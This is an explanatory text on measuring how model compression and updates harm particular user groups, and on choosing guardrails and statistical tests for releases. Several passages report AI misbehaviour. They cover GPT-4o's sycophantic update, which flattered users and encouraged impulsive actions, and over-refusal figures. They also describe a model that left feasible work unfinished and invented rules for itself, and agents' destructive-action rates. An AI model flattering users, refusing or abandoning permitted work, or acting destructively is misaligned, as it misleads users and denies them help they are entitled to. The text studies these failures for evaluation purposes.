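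In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) measured how pruning image classifiers affects individual classes. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared accuracy class by class, after subtracting the overall change. Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy on ImageNet by 0.8 points, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Removing 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy by 4.1 points and affected 637 classes in this way. The average loss among the affected classes was much larger than the average gain.

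The test falsely flags about 5% of unchanged classes, or roughly 50 in 1,000, so chance alone may explain the mildest result, 58 classes after quantisation to 16 bits. Chance cannot explain the higher counts, but some of the damage matters less than it seems. When people inspected a sample of the photographs that pruned and unpruned networks classified differently, they judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of them, compared with 9% of other photographs.

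Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, sorted conditions in chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions by how common they were, which Hooker and colleagues had not done for ImageNet classes. In the X-ray data, the most common label has 507 times as many training images as the rarest. With all four pruning methods they tried, rarer conditions generally lost accuracy earlier and lost more of it, though there were exceptions. Their overall score counts every condition equally, but a mean over 20 labels can still look acceptable when a few of them collapse. Khalid and colleagues suspect that a network learns common diseases in several redundant ways and rare ones in only a few, which makes the rare ones easier to delete by accident, but they did not test this directly.

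### English text and Lithuanian users

The largest measured gap is in language models. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, pruned four models built from many small subnetworks, called experts, of which each token uses only a few. Deleting whole experts saves memory. To choose which ones to delete, the pruning method, REAP, runs the model on a sample of text called the *calibration set* and scores each expert j:

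$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\, \lVert f_j(x) \rVert$$

Here X_j is the set of calibration tokens that the model sends to the expert, g is the weight that the model gives the expert's output for a token, and the last term is the size of that output. REAP deletes the experts with the lowest scores. An expert that receives no calibration tokens scores zero, so REAP deletes it first. The calibration text is almost always English, so Lithuanian has no influence on which experts REAP deletes.

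Rasymas and Kvedaras then gave the models the same 900 multiple-choice reading questions in both languages. When they used English text to choose which quarter of the experts to remove, the median loss was 1.7 points in English and 21.4 points in Lithuanian. In the worst case, Qwen3-30B fell from 94.3% to 93.3% in English and from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. If Lithuanian made up 1% of a product's traffic, that drop would lower the average by less than 0.7 points.

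This was mostly neglect, not a trade-off. When Rasymas and Kvedaras calibrated on Lithuanian text instead, most of the Lithuanian loss disappeared, and English reading comprehension was on average 2.5 points better than with English calibration. Only the models' ability to predict English text got slightly worse. REAP kept 90–94% of the same experts with either calibration set, so the damage came from a small number of deletions. In the last layers, Lithuanian text relies on very few experts, with eight receiving 55–72% of its selections, compared with 19–39% for English. But when half the experts were removed, even the models calibrated on Lithuanian lost 6 to 15 points in that language.

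Quantisation can be just as uneven. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, tested five models on translation between English and 55 other languages and scored the results with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. When they stored the weights of Qwen3-8B in about 2 bits each, scores for translation from English fell by 2 points for Japanese and French and by 17 for Bengali and Malayalam. At 4 bits, the largest models rarely lost more than a point, but one method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 9.7 points from Malayalam into English and by only 0.3 from French. In general, the languages that a model handled worst before compression lost the most. Marie and Fujita do not average their scores across languages, because a COMET point does not mean the same thing in every language.

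Even a score for one language can be too coarse, because it can combine small losses on some questions with large losses on others. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports that quantising Qwen 3.5 4B lowered its score by 1.0 points on common-sense questions written originally in Swahili and by 11.65 points on questions translated into Swahili.

Other experiments found no such unevenness. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no disproportionate loss in other languages when Llama 3.3 70B was quantised using English text. Using non-English text instead did not significantly help. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that English calibration stayed competitive across seven languages when experts were pruned moderately, and fell behind only when they were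 pruned aggressively.

These results are fairly consistent. Large models lose little under mild quantisation, and languages with plenty of training data tolerate most of the compression that English does. The severe losses come from heavier compression, smaller models, or languages that are scarce in the training data. Lithuanian, for example, makes up 0.17% of a recent archive of web pages, compared with 42.6% for English. Compressed models don't always do badly in minority languages, but English tests don't detect it when they do.

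### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

A group of users can also suffer even when nobody has changed the model. In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

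About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server as the earlier request. Some users therefore got one bad answer after another while most noticed nothing, and Anthropic received contradictory reports.

An average would barely have changed at first. Even if a request on the wrong server had been 20 percentage points less likely to get a good answer (an invented figure), the overall success rate would have fallen by only 0.16 points.

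Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks failed. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The other two bugs, introduced on 25 and 26 August, added different symptoms: one occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make the model skip the most probable next word. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately link them to that day's traffic change. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous evaluations on its live systems.

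These were infrastructure faults, so the case shows how an average conceals harm to some users, not how an optimiser accepts that harm in return for better answers elsewhere. The affected requests had only their servers in common, not a language or topic, so a minimum score for each language would not have caught the problem. Few teams would think to list servers as a segment.

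## Choosing guardrails for cost, latency, refusals and safety violations

Most products built on a language model need guardrails for cost, latency, refusals and safety violations. The obvious measure of each can improve while customers end up worse off, usually because it averages over very different cases or adds together things that should be measured separately.

### Cost per successful task

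A cost guardrail measures dollars spent per successful task. Teams often track dollars per call instead, because that is the figure on the bill. A version that costs less per call but fails more often then looks like a saving, even if it costs more per successful task.

Suppose the current support assistant costs $0.020 per conversation and solves the user's problem in 80% of them, so each solved problem costs $0.025. A candidate replacement costs $0.018 per conversation but solves only 60% of problems, so each solved problem costs $0.030. Switching to the candidate would reduce the cost per conversation by 10% but raise the cost per solved problem by 20%.

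The calculation is c/s, the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. It fits tasks that people simply retry until they work. A customer whose problem remains unsolved is more likely to ask for a human, and then the full cost of a conversation is

$$c + (1 - s)\,h$$

where h is the cost of the human's time. If h is $4, the incumbent costs $0.82 per conversation and the candidate $1.62. The saving of a fifth of a cent on the model has added 80 cents in wages.

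The price per token is an even worse guide, since models differ in how many tokens and steps they need. The Latent Space newsletter's *Codex usage up >10x in 6 months to 7M users* (2026) reports that people comparing coding agents are shifting from token prices to cost per task. It cites Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, which found that tasks led by Claude Fable 5 could cost less than tasks led by Claude Opus 4.8. Cognition says this is because Fable 5 delegated better and wasted less work. Fable 5 made no code edits itself in 81% of the runs it led.

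### Heavy users and the median

Cost varies widely between tasks because a long agent session can use hundreds of times as many tokens as a quick question. Suppose 95 of every 100 tasks cost 1 cent and the other five cost $1.00. The median is 1 cent and the mean is about 6 cents. If a candidate cuts the cheap tasks to 0.9 cents but raises the expensive ones to $1.60, the median falls by 10% and the mean rises by 49%, to about 8.9 cents. The bill is the sum of all task costs, so it follows the mean. A high percentile also shows whether a small number of customers account for the increase.

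The best-documented case is GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI missed its long tail of heavy usage before the launch, as Thibault Sottiaux admitted in the post of 29 July 2026 that Xu and Wu cite. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had claimed that GPT-5.6 was up to 54% more token-efficient than its predecessor at agentic coding. But some users of the highest reasoning setting complained that it used up their limits much faster than GPT-5.5 had, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*.

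Both can be true, because "up to 54%" is the best case and the complaints came from users of the most expensive setting. On the day of Sottiaux's remark, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) also advertised that Sol beat Claude Fable 5 on an index of coding benchmarks at less than half the cost, but a total like that can't show what happens to the heaviest users.

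The increase could be large. In *GPT-5.6 Sol Uses Twice the Tokens of GPT-5.5*, the developer Schmalbach compared logs from two 14-day periods of his own work, both at the "xhigh" reasoning setting. Tokens per session rose from 7.30 million to 16.45 million. The sessions did not cover the same tasks, so part of the rise may come from harder work.

Xu and Wu found that the change in token use from GPT-5.5 to Sol on identical questions depended on the type of task. The 95th percentile fell by 19% on graduate-level knowledge questions. On olympiad mathematics, it rose by 4% while the median fell by 4%. The large rise in the tail occurred only on IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions. They used single questions at medium effort, so their data exclude the long multi-agent sessions that users complained about.

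OpenAI's fixes seem to apply mainly to those sessions. Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the text Sol could take in at once from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. According to Latent Space, OpenAI also fixed a bug that made the model start too many helper agents at high reasoning settings. Typical requests would seldom reach either condition, so the test set for a cost guardrail needs to include some long tasks at the most expensive settings.

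When customers pay a flat subscription, the company bears the cost of the heaviest usage. Willison (2025) quotes an Anthropic announcement that new weekly limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. One user on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model.

### Latency at the slow end

Latency is the time between a request and its reply, in seconds. For a chatbot that displays its answer as it writes, teams usually measure the time to the first word separately from the time to the last. For an agent, the relevant figure is the time to finish the task.

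The usual mistake with latency is to report the mean. If 95% of the incumbent's replies take 1 second and 5% take 9 seconds, the mean is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9, or 1.40 seconds. If a candidate answers 94% of requests in 0.7 seconds and 6% in 11 seconds, its mean is 1.32 seconds. The candidate's mean is lower, but its slow replies are slower and more common.

High percentiles show this, with the 99th rising from 9 seconds to 11. But a single percentile can mislead. The 95th jumps from 1 second to 11 because the share of slow replies grew from 5% to 6%, passing the 5% cutoff. If it had doubled from 2% to 4%, the 95th percentile would not have shown the increase. Teams can avoid this by reporting two or three percentiles, or by counting the replies that take longer than customers will tolerate. In this example, the share of replies slower than 5 seconds rises from 5% to 6%.

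Latency also depends on how busy the servers are. Vaughan (2026), a blogger who covers OpenAI's coding tool Codex, reports one user's daily figures. Between 12 and 19 July 2026, the mean response time rose from 18 seconds to 59, and the 90th percentile rose from 33 seconds to 154. Vaughan's suspected causes include heavier load after OpenAI reset usage limits and opened GPT-5.6 to everybody. A team that measured the incumbent in a quiet week and the candidate in a week like that one would blame the candidate for delays caused by load, so it has to run both versions over the same period.

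An agent may call the model many times in a row, so rare delays accumulate. If 5% of calls are slow and a task needs 20 calls, the chance of at least one slow call is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Percentiles for single calls are therefore a poor measure of how long people wait for the finished task. A version that fails more often can also seem faster, because refusals and crashes usually come back quickly. Comparing latency only on tasks that both versions complete removes this effect.

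### Three changes to Claude Code

When speed or cost is the target, quality needs a guardrail. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to Claude Code in March and April 2026 to save time or tokens. Each made the product worse for some users. The changes did not affect customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

The first change was to reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model thinks before it answers. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort was only slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, so on 4 March Anthropic made it the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most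 people kept the default, and on 7 April Anthropic changed the default back to high effort.

The tests had detected this loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much it mattered. Users told the company they would rather have the more intelligent setting by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks. A result for "the majority of tasks" also doesn't show how much performance fell on the hardest tasks, which may be the ones where people most want a capable assistant.

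The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make resuming a session after a break cheaper and faster. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning from the conversation once. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning at every later turn as well. The model kept working but progressively lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The repeated clearing also stopped the servers from reusing stored work, which probably raised costs. Anthropic believes this is also why some users' limits ran out faster than expected.

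Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and staff's own use of the product all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third change was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so the line limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing found no regression, and Anthropic released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic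 withdrew the line on 20 April.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic at first found this hard to distinguish from the normal variation in complaints. OpenAI had a similar experience with Codex in 2025. Its *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* says engineers began investigating users' reports even though neither their own usage nor the main product metrics showed any immediate sign of trouble.

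Tracking how the agent works might have given an earlier warning. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had gone from doing research before editing code to editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found.

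Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it has promised to gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public.

### Refusals of harmless and harmful requests

A refusal guardrail needs two rates. *Over-refusal* means refusing a request that the system should have answered, and its rate is the percentage of harmless requests refused. The other rate is the percentage of harmful requests refused. The first should be low and the second high, so adding them together makes the result meaningless. In this invented test of 900 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, the candidate is worse on both, but the total is unchanged:

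| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused (of 900) | 18 (2.0%) | 38 (4.2%) |
| Harmful requests refused (of 100) | 90 (90%) | 70 (70%) |
| **All requests refused (of 1,000)** | **108 (10.8%)** | **108 (10.8%)** |

Researchers began building tests for over-refusal after early chatbots refused harmless questions because of alarming words. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. One example is a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. It also has 200 harmful prompts, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 prompts generated with language models.

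The measured refusal rate depends partly on how a team detects refusals. The oldest detectors search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", while newer ones use another model to judge the answer. Wizwand's leaderboard *Over-refusal Compliance on OR Seemingly Toxic* scores five methods for reducing over-refusal with three detectors. One method gets 69% compliance with a keyword filter, 65% with GPT-4o as judge and 60% with GPT-5.1, but the five methods rank in the same order under all three detectors. Comparing two versions with one detector is therefore safer than setting a fixed limit and later switching detectors.

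By 2026, leading models rarely refused plainly harmless requests in standard tests. Developers publish such results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. According to hugobowne's online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model refused 0.06% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6 and 0.41% for Sonnet 4.6.

In the same summary, Mythos Preview responded safely to 97.84% of harmful requests and Opus 4.6 to 99.27%. The share of unsafe responses therefore roughly tripled, from 0.73% with Opus 4.6 to 2.16% with Mythos Preview. Almost all of the increase came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. A guardrail on the overall rate with a tolerance of 2 points would have allowed this increase.

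Other models show the same tension between the two rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent, without the live product's extra safeguards. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks, but it also refused malicious requests least often. By contrast, in Anthropic's cyber-related tests in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more. Changes like these may reflect only a general shift in how readily a model helps, whereas a better ability to tell harmless requests from harmful ones should improve both rates.

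When a rate is as low as 0.06%, an easy test can barely show further improvement. The contents page of one of Anthropic's system cards therefore lists harder versions of both the benign and the harmful tests alongside the standard ones.

Some refusals come from outside the model, because many products also run a *classifier*, a smaller program that blocks requests or answers it flags as dangerous. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards while it worked to reduce the number of harmless requests that its classifiers blocked. An over-refusal test should run through the whole product, because a test of the model alone would miss these blocks.

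An agent can refuse without a refusal message, by leaving work unfinished. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian trade-press article, cites figures on this from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In repeated coding tests, the model left feasible work undone in 6–13% of sessions of medium and high complexity, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. On open-ended research tasks of medium complexity, it stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic suggested that users' complaints about unfinished tasks might stem from excessive caution, because in long sessions the model sometimes invents rules for itself and follows them too strictly.

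The article also describes restrictions, hidden from users, that Anthropic placed on Fable 5 for its first two days in June 2026. They affected requests about building advanced language models, which Anthropic estimates were about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic has since called the practice a mistake and now displays a message when it blocks a request. A count of refusal messages would have missed these cases too, so for agents it makes sense to count unfinished harmless tasks as well as explicit refusals.

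### Safety violations and rare events

A safety violation is an output or action that breaks a rule the team wrote in advance, such as revealing another customer's data or deleting files without permission. Violations are counted per thousand or per million requests, or per session for an agent. They are usually rare, and the most common mistake is to treat a test that found none as evidence that there are none.

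Suppose the true violation rate is p and the team runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound, which comes from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,000 clean trials, the bound is about 0.3%. A product with a million conversations a month could therefore have up to 3,000 violations a month and still be consistent with that test. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials.

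For the same reason, finding no violations when testing two versions doesn't show that they are equally safe. If the incumbent violates a rule once in 10,000 conversations and the candidate once in 1,000, the candidate's violation rate is ten times as high, but it has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-conversation test without a violation.

The bound also relies on assumptions that often fail in practice. A thousand rewordings of ten attacks are closer to ten independent trials than to a thousand. If the grader detects only 80% of violations, finding none in 1,000 trials allows a true violation rate as high as about 0.37%. The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test, and an attacker will keep looking for others that work.

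Teams can learn more from a limited number of trials by testing the situations in which violations are likely. Suppose 1% of the support assistant's conversations involve a request to change account ownership, and data leaks can happen only there. If a test of 1,000 such conversations finds no leaks, it puts an upper bound of 0.3% on the leak rate among them, and 0.003% over all traffic. Establishing the same bound with ordinary conversations would take about 100,000 trials. This method fails if leaks also happen in situations the team has not thought of.

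Adding all violations together counts a rude remark the same as a leaked password. Suppose the incumbent has 40 minor and 2 serious violations in a test, and the candidate has 20 minor and 6 serious ones. The total falls from 42 to 26 even though serious violations triple. Counts of 2 and 6 are too small to prove a change, but they justify a larger test of serious violations. Setting a separate limit for each severity class prevents a drop in minor violations from hiding a rise in serious ones. A team might tolerate a few minor violations per thousand conversations but reject a candidate after a single critical one.

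Failures can also become more severe as they become rarer. hugobowne's *Overview* summarises the Mythos Preview card, giving a rate of destructive actions of 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier, and Anthropic's warning that the rare failures of a more capable model can do more damage. The rate fell by a factor of about 31, so total expected harm would still have risen if the average destructive action had become more than about 31 times as damaging. Nobody has measured how much more damaging these actions have become, so the lower rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the newer model is safer.

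### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even careful measurement misses a harm that none of the guardrails cover. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

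The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it did not establish how much each change contributed. The finished candidate therefore needs to be checked even if each change has been checked separately.

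OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But the A/B test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns, and people can prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. Sycophancy could therefore raise the score, so the test was probably misleading as a check for it.

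Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had not asked the testers to look for it, and no evaluation in the release process tracked it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive numbers, and it released the update because of the users' response. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began a full rollback to the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

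OpenAI already had safety evaluations that could block a release, but these focused on direct harm by malicious users. It mostly used its tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception to track progress. A metric is a guardrail only if it can stop a release. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch.

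A simple sycophancy guardrail could use questions with known answers. Testers ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a wrong opinion, and count how often the model abandons a correct answer to agree with the user. If that happened on 40 of 500 questions with the incumbent and 90 with the candidate, the rate would have risen from 8% to 18%. This rate doesn't depend on whether users liked the answers. The test would catch only one form of sycophancy, and would probably miss a model encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI has also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good.

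## Combining a primary metric and its guardrails in one decision

Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had to weigh good A/B results against testers' unease. Most teams face similar trade-offs, because few candidates improve every metric. A team can combine its metrics into a weighted sum, maximise one metric while setting limits on the others, or draw up a shortlist and let a person choose. With the same scores, a team could choose a different candidate depending on the method. Because scores come from samples, a team that sets limits also needs a statistical test to judge whether a candidate stays within them.

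### Weighted sums, limits and Pareto fronts

Let m_j(x) be the score of candidate x on metric j, with every metric written so that higher is better. Cost and delay therefore count as negative numbers. A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight w_j and selects the candidate with the highest total:

$$\arg\max_x \sum_j w_j\, m_j(x)$$

The traffic-weighted average is one example.

The second method maximises the primary metric, here metric 1, among the candidates that meet a limit τ_j on each of the others:

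$$\arg\max_x\ m_1(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_j(x) \ge \tau_j \ \text{ for every } j \ne 1$$

The third method starts from a comparison between pairs. Candidate y *dominates* candidate x if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one:

$$m_j(y) \ge m_j(x)\ \text{ for all } j, \quad \text{and} \quad m_j(y) > m_j(x)\ \text{ for some } j$$

The *Pareto front* is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

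Suppose three candidates have these scores for quality and speed:

| Candidate | Quality | Speed | Sum, weights 70/30 | Sum, weights 50/50 | Sum, weights 30/70 | At least 70 on both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 60 | **81** | **75** | 69 | No |
| Q | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 | **Yes** |
| R | 60 | 90 | 69 | **75** | **81** | No |

*Invented example. Bold marks the winner under each rule.*

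All three are on the Pareto front, and only Q meets a minimum of 70 on both metrics, but no choice of weights selects Q. If quality has weight w and speed has weight 1 − w, P scores 60 + 30w, R scores 90 − 30w, and Q always scores 74. P scores highest when w is above one half, and R scores highest when it is below. At exactly one half, P and R tie at 75, ahead of Q.

This happens because the midpoint between P and R is (75, 75), which is better than Q on both metrics. Whatever the weights, at least one of P and R has a total at least as high as the midpoint's, so Q always scores lower than one of them. If a team wanted a balanced version and adjusted the weights gradually, the winner would switch directly from R to P. Even if Q scored 76 on both metrics, it would win only when w was between about 0.47 and 0.53.

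If the team sent half its traffic to P and half to R, it would average 75 on each metric, but every customer would get a version that scores 60 on one of them. Another way to find Q is to replace the sum with a *Chebyshev* score, which is the largest of a candidate's weighted shortfalls from the best score on each metric. With equal weights, this method selects Q, which falls 16 points short on both metrics, while P and R each fall 30 points short on one.

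### When weights are the better choice

A hard limit can rule out a large gain because of a trivial breach. Suppose the support assistant's average delay must not exceed 5 seconds. One candidate solves 92% of conversations with a delay of 5.02 seconds, and another solves 86.2% with a delay of 4.98 seconds. The limit rules out the first, although few customers would give up nearly 6 percentage points of success to save 0.04 seconds. If the team had decided that a second of delay was worth 3 percentage points of success, a weighted sum would have put the first candidate ahead by 5.7 points.

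With weights, a candidate also gets credit for improvements that make no difference under a limit. Under the 5-second limit, a candidate that solves 86.2% in 4.98 seconds beats one that solves 86.1% in 2 seconds. To set weights, the team has to state in advance how much delay a gain in quality is worth, and colleagues can then dispute the figure. A limit also implies a trade-off, but nobody has to state it. No gain in quality can make up for even a small breach, and a slowdown within the limit doesn't count against a candidate at all.

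It is hard to set an exchange rate between the primary metric and a guardrail that the team would accept in every case. If each second of delay counts as 3 points lost, a 7-point gain also justifies two more seconds of delay, which may be more than customers will tolerate. Most teams would not accept a leaked password for any gain, so a limit fits better there.

Weights are easiest to defend when a market has already set them. Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *MO-CAPO*, measure the cost of a prompt by adding its input and output tokens at the prices that vendors charge:

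$$\text{cost} = w_{\text{in}} \times \text{input tokens} + w_{\text{out}} \times \text{output tokens}$$

For Claude Opus 4.6, the average prices they found were $2.72 per million input tokens and $25.43 per million output tokens, so an output token counts about nine times as much as an input token. A point of accuracy has no market price. CAPO, the earlier prompt optimiser they build on, subtracts a penalty for long prompts from the accuracy score, and users must set the size of that penalty before they know which trade-offs are available.

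A Pareto front only postpones that choice until the team can see the options. The front also grows with the number of metrics. If two candidates are equally likely to win on each of ten unrelated metrics, the chance that either beats the other on all ten is 1 in 512, so nearly every candidate ends up on the front. A front is therefore most useful for two or three metrics, with limits on the rest.

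Some rules combine these methods. AgentX, for example, sends candidates that fail a guardrail to human review. Training methods that enforce limits give each limit an adjustable penalty weight, called a multiplier.

### Why "no significant harm" is weak evidence

A limit on a guardrail applies to the candidate's true effect, and the team sees only an estimate. Let δ be the true difference between candidate and incumbent, with positive values meaning improvement, and let ν be the non-inferiority margin. Schultzberg and colleagues use three kinds of test, which differ in what they assume until the data contradict it:

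| Test | Assumption at the start | What a significant result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | δ ≤ 0 | The candidate is better |
| Inferiority | δ ≥ 0 | The candidate is worse |
| Non-inferiority | δ ≤ −ν | Any worsening is smaller than the margin |

A candidate passes an *inferiority test* unless there is enough evidence of harm. A *non-inferiority test* assumes that the candidate is unacceptably worse, and the candidate passes only if the data rule that out.

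Spotify's *Lesson 1*, from a course on its testing software, applies both tests to one result. Purchases per visitor fall by 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7% to +0.3%. The interval includes zero, so an inferiority test finds no significant harm. But the interval also includes a fall of 0.7%, so the data do not show that the change is harmless. If the company has decided that it can accept a fall of 1%, the candidate passes the non-inferiority test because the whole interval is above −1%. It would not have passed with a margin of 0.5%.

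The difference matters most in small tests. Suppose a team tolerates 50 ms of extra delay, and it tests one candidate that adds no delay and another that adds 60 ms. In a small test, the estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of 50 ms. In a test with 25 times as much data, the standard error is 10 ms. Each candidate then has the following chance of passing, if both tests use a one-sided 5% threshold:

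| | Small test: no added delay | Small test: 60 ms slower | Large test: no added delay | Large test: 60 ms slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferiority test | 95% | 67% | 95% | under 0.1% |
| Non-inferiority test | 26% | 3% | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

*Invented example.*

In the small test, the inferiority test passes the slow candidate two times out of three. A team that relied on it could get more harmful changes approved by collecting less data. Under the non-inferiority test, a lack of data counts against the candidate, so even the harmless one usually fails, which means only that the team doesn't know enough yet.

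Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Test?* gives a similar example with the same margin of 50 ms. If the interval for the added load time runs from 5 to 35 ms, the candidate passes, because even the upper end is below 50 ms. If it runs from 5 to 65 ms, the test is inconclusive, and only more data can settle whether the slowdown is tolerable.

Both intervals exclude zero, however, so the page is significantly slower in both cases. Spotify gives conflicting advice about whether to ship when this happens. On the page with the latency example, it says the team can ship, while *Lesson 1* describes an automatic check that advises against launching any feature that makes a guardrail significantly worse, even if the change is within the guardrail's margin.

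Schultzberg and colleagues defend the extra check as protection against margins that are too generous. But very large tests can detect a slowdown of 2 ms, and if every detectable slowdown blocks a launch, the team no longer has a 50 ms margin in practice. A team that trusts its margins could treat a detectable slowdown within the margin as a warning and still allow the launch.

### Choosing the margin

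Statistics can show how much data is needed to test a margin, but how much harm is acceptable is a judgement about the product. *Lesson 1* suggests asking how much worsening the business could accept, and how small a change must be for the two versions to be practically equal.

A team can make the judgement less arbitrary by comparing the harm with the expected gain. Suppose each extra second of delay makes one customer in 200 give up, and the smallest gain worth shipping is one more solved conversation in every 100. Two extra seconds would cancel that gain, so the margin has to be well below two seconds. With a margin of half a second, at least three-quarters of the gain would remain. This calculation needs an exchange rate between the two metrics, as a weighted sum does, but the team uses it only once, to set the margin.

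The margin also determines how much data the test needs. For a candidate that truly makes no difference, the number of observations required for each version is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\nu^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the metric across requests. The z terms depend on the error rates the team accepts. They are 1.64 for a 5% chance of passing a candidate exactly at the margin, and 0.84 for 80% power. If response times have a standard deviation of 1,000 ms, testing against a 50 ms margin requires about 4,950 requests per version. Halving the margin to 25 ms quadruples that to about 19,800.

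A wide margin is tempting because it requires a smaller sample. *What is a Non-inferiority Test?* warns that if the margin is too loose, every experiment passes, including harmful ones. If it is too tight, it blocks most experiments, and frustrated teams may remove the guardrail.

The formula also underestimates the sample needed for ordinary product changes. It assumes a true difference of zero, but Microsoft's experimenters found that almost any new feature slows a page slightly. If the candidate really adds 20 ms, only 30 ms of the margin is left for sampling error. With 4,950 requests per version, its chance of passing falls from 80% to about 44%, even though 20 ms is well within the team's stated tolerance. A team that expects a small slowdown should replace ν in the formula with the margin minus that slowdown, which raises the requirement here to about 13,700 requests per version.

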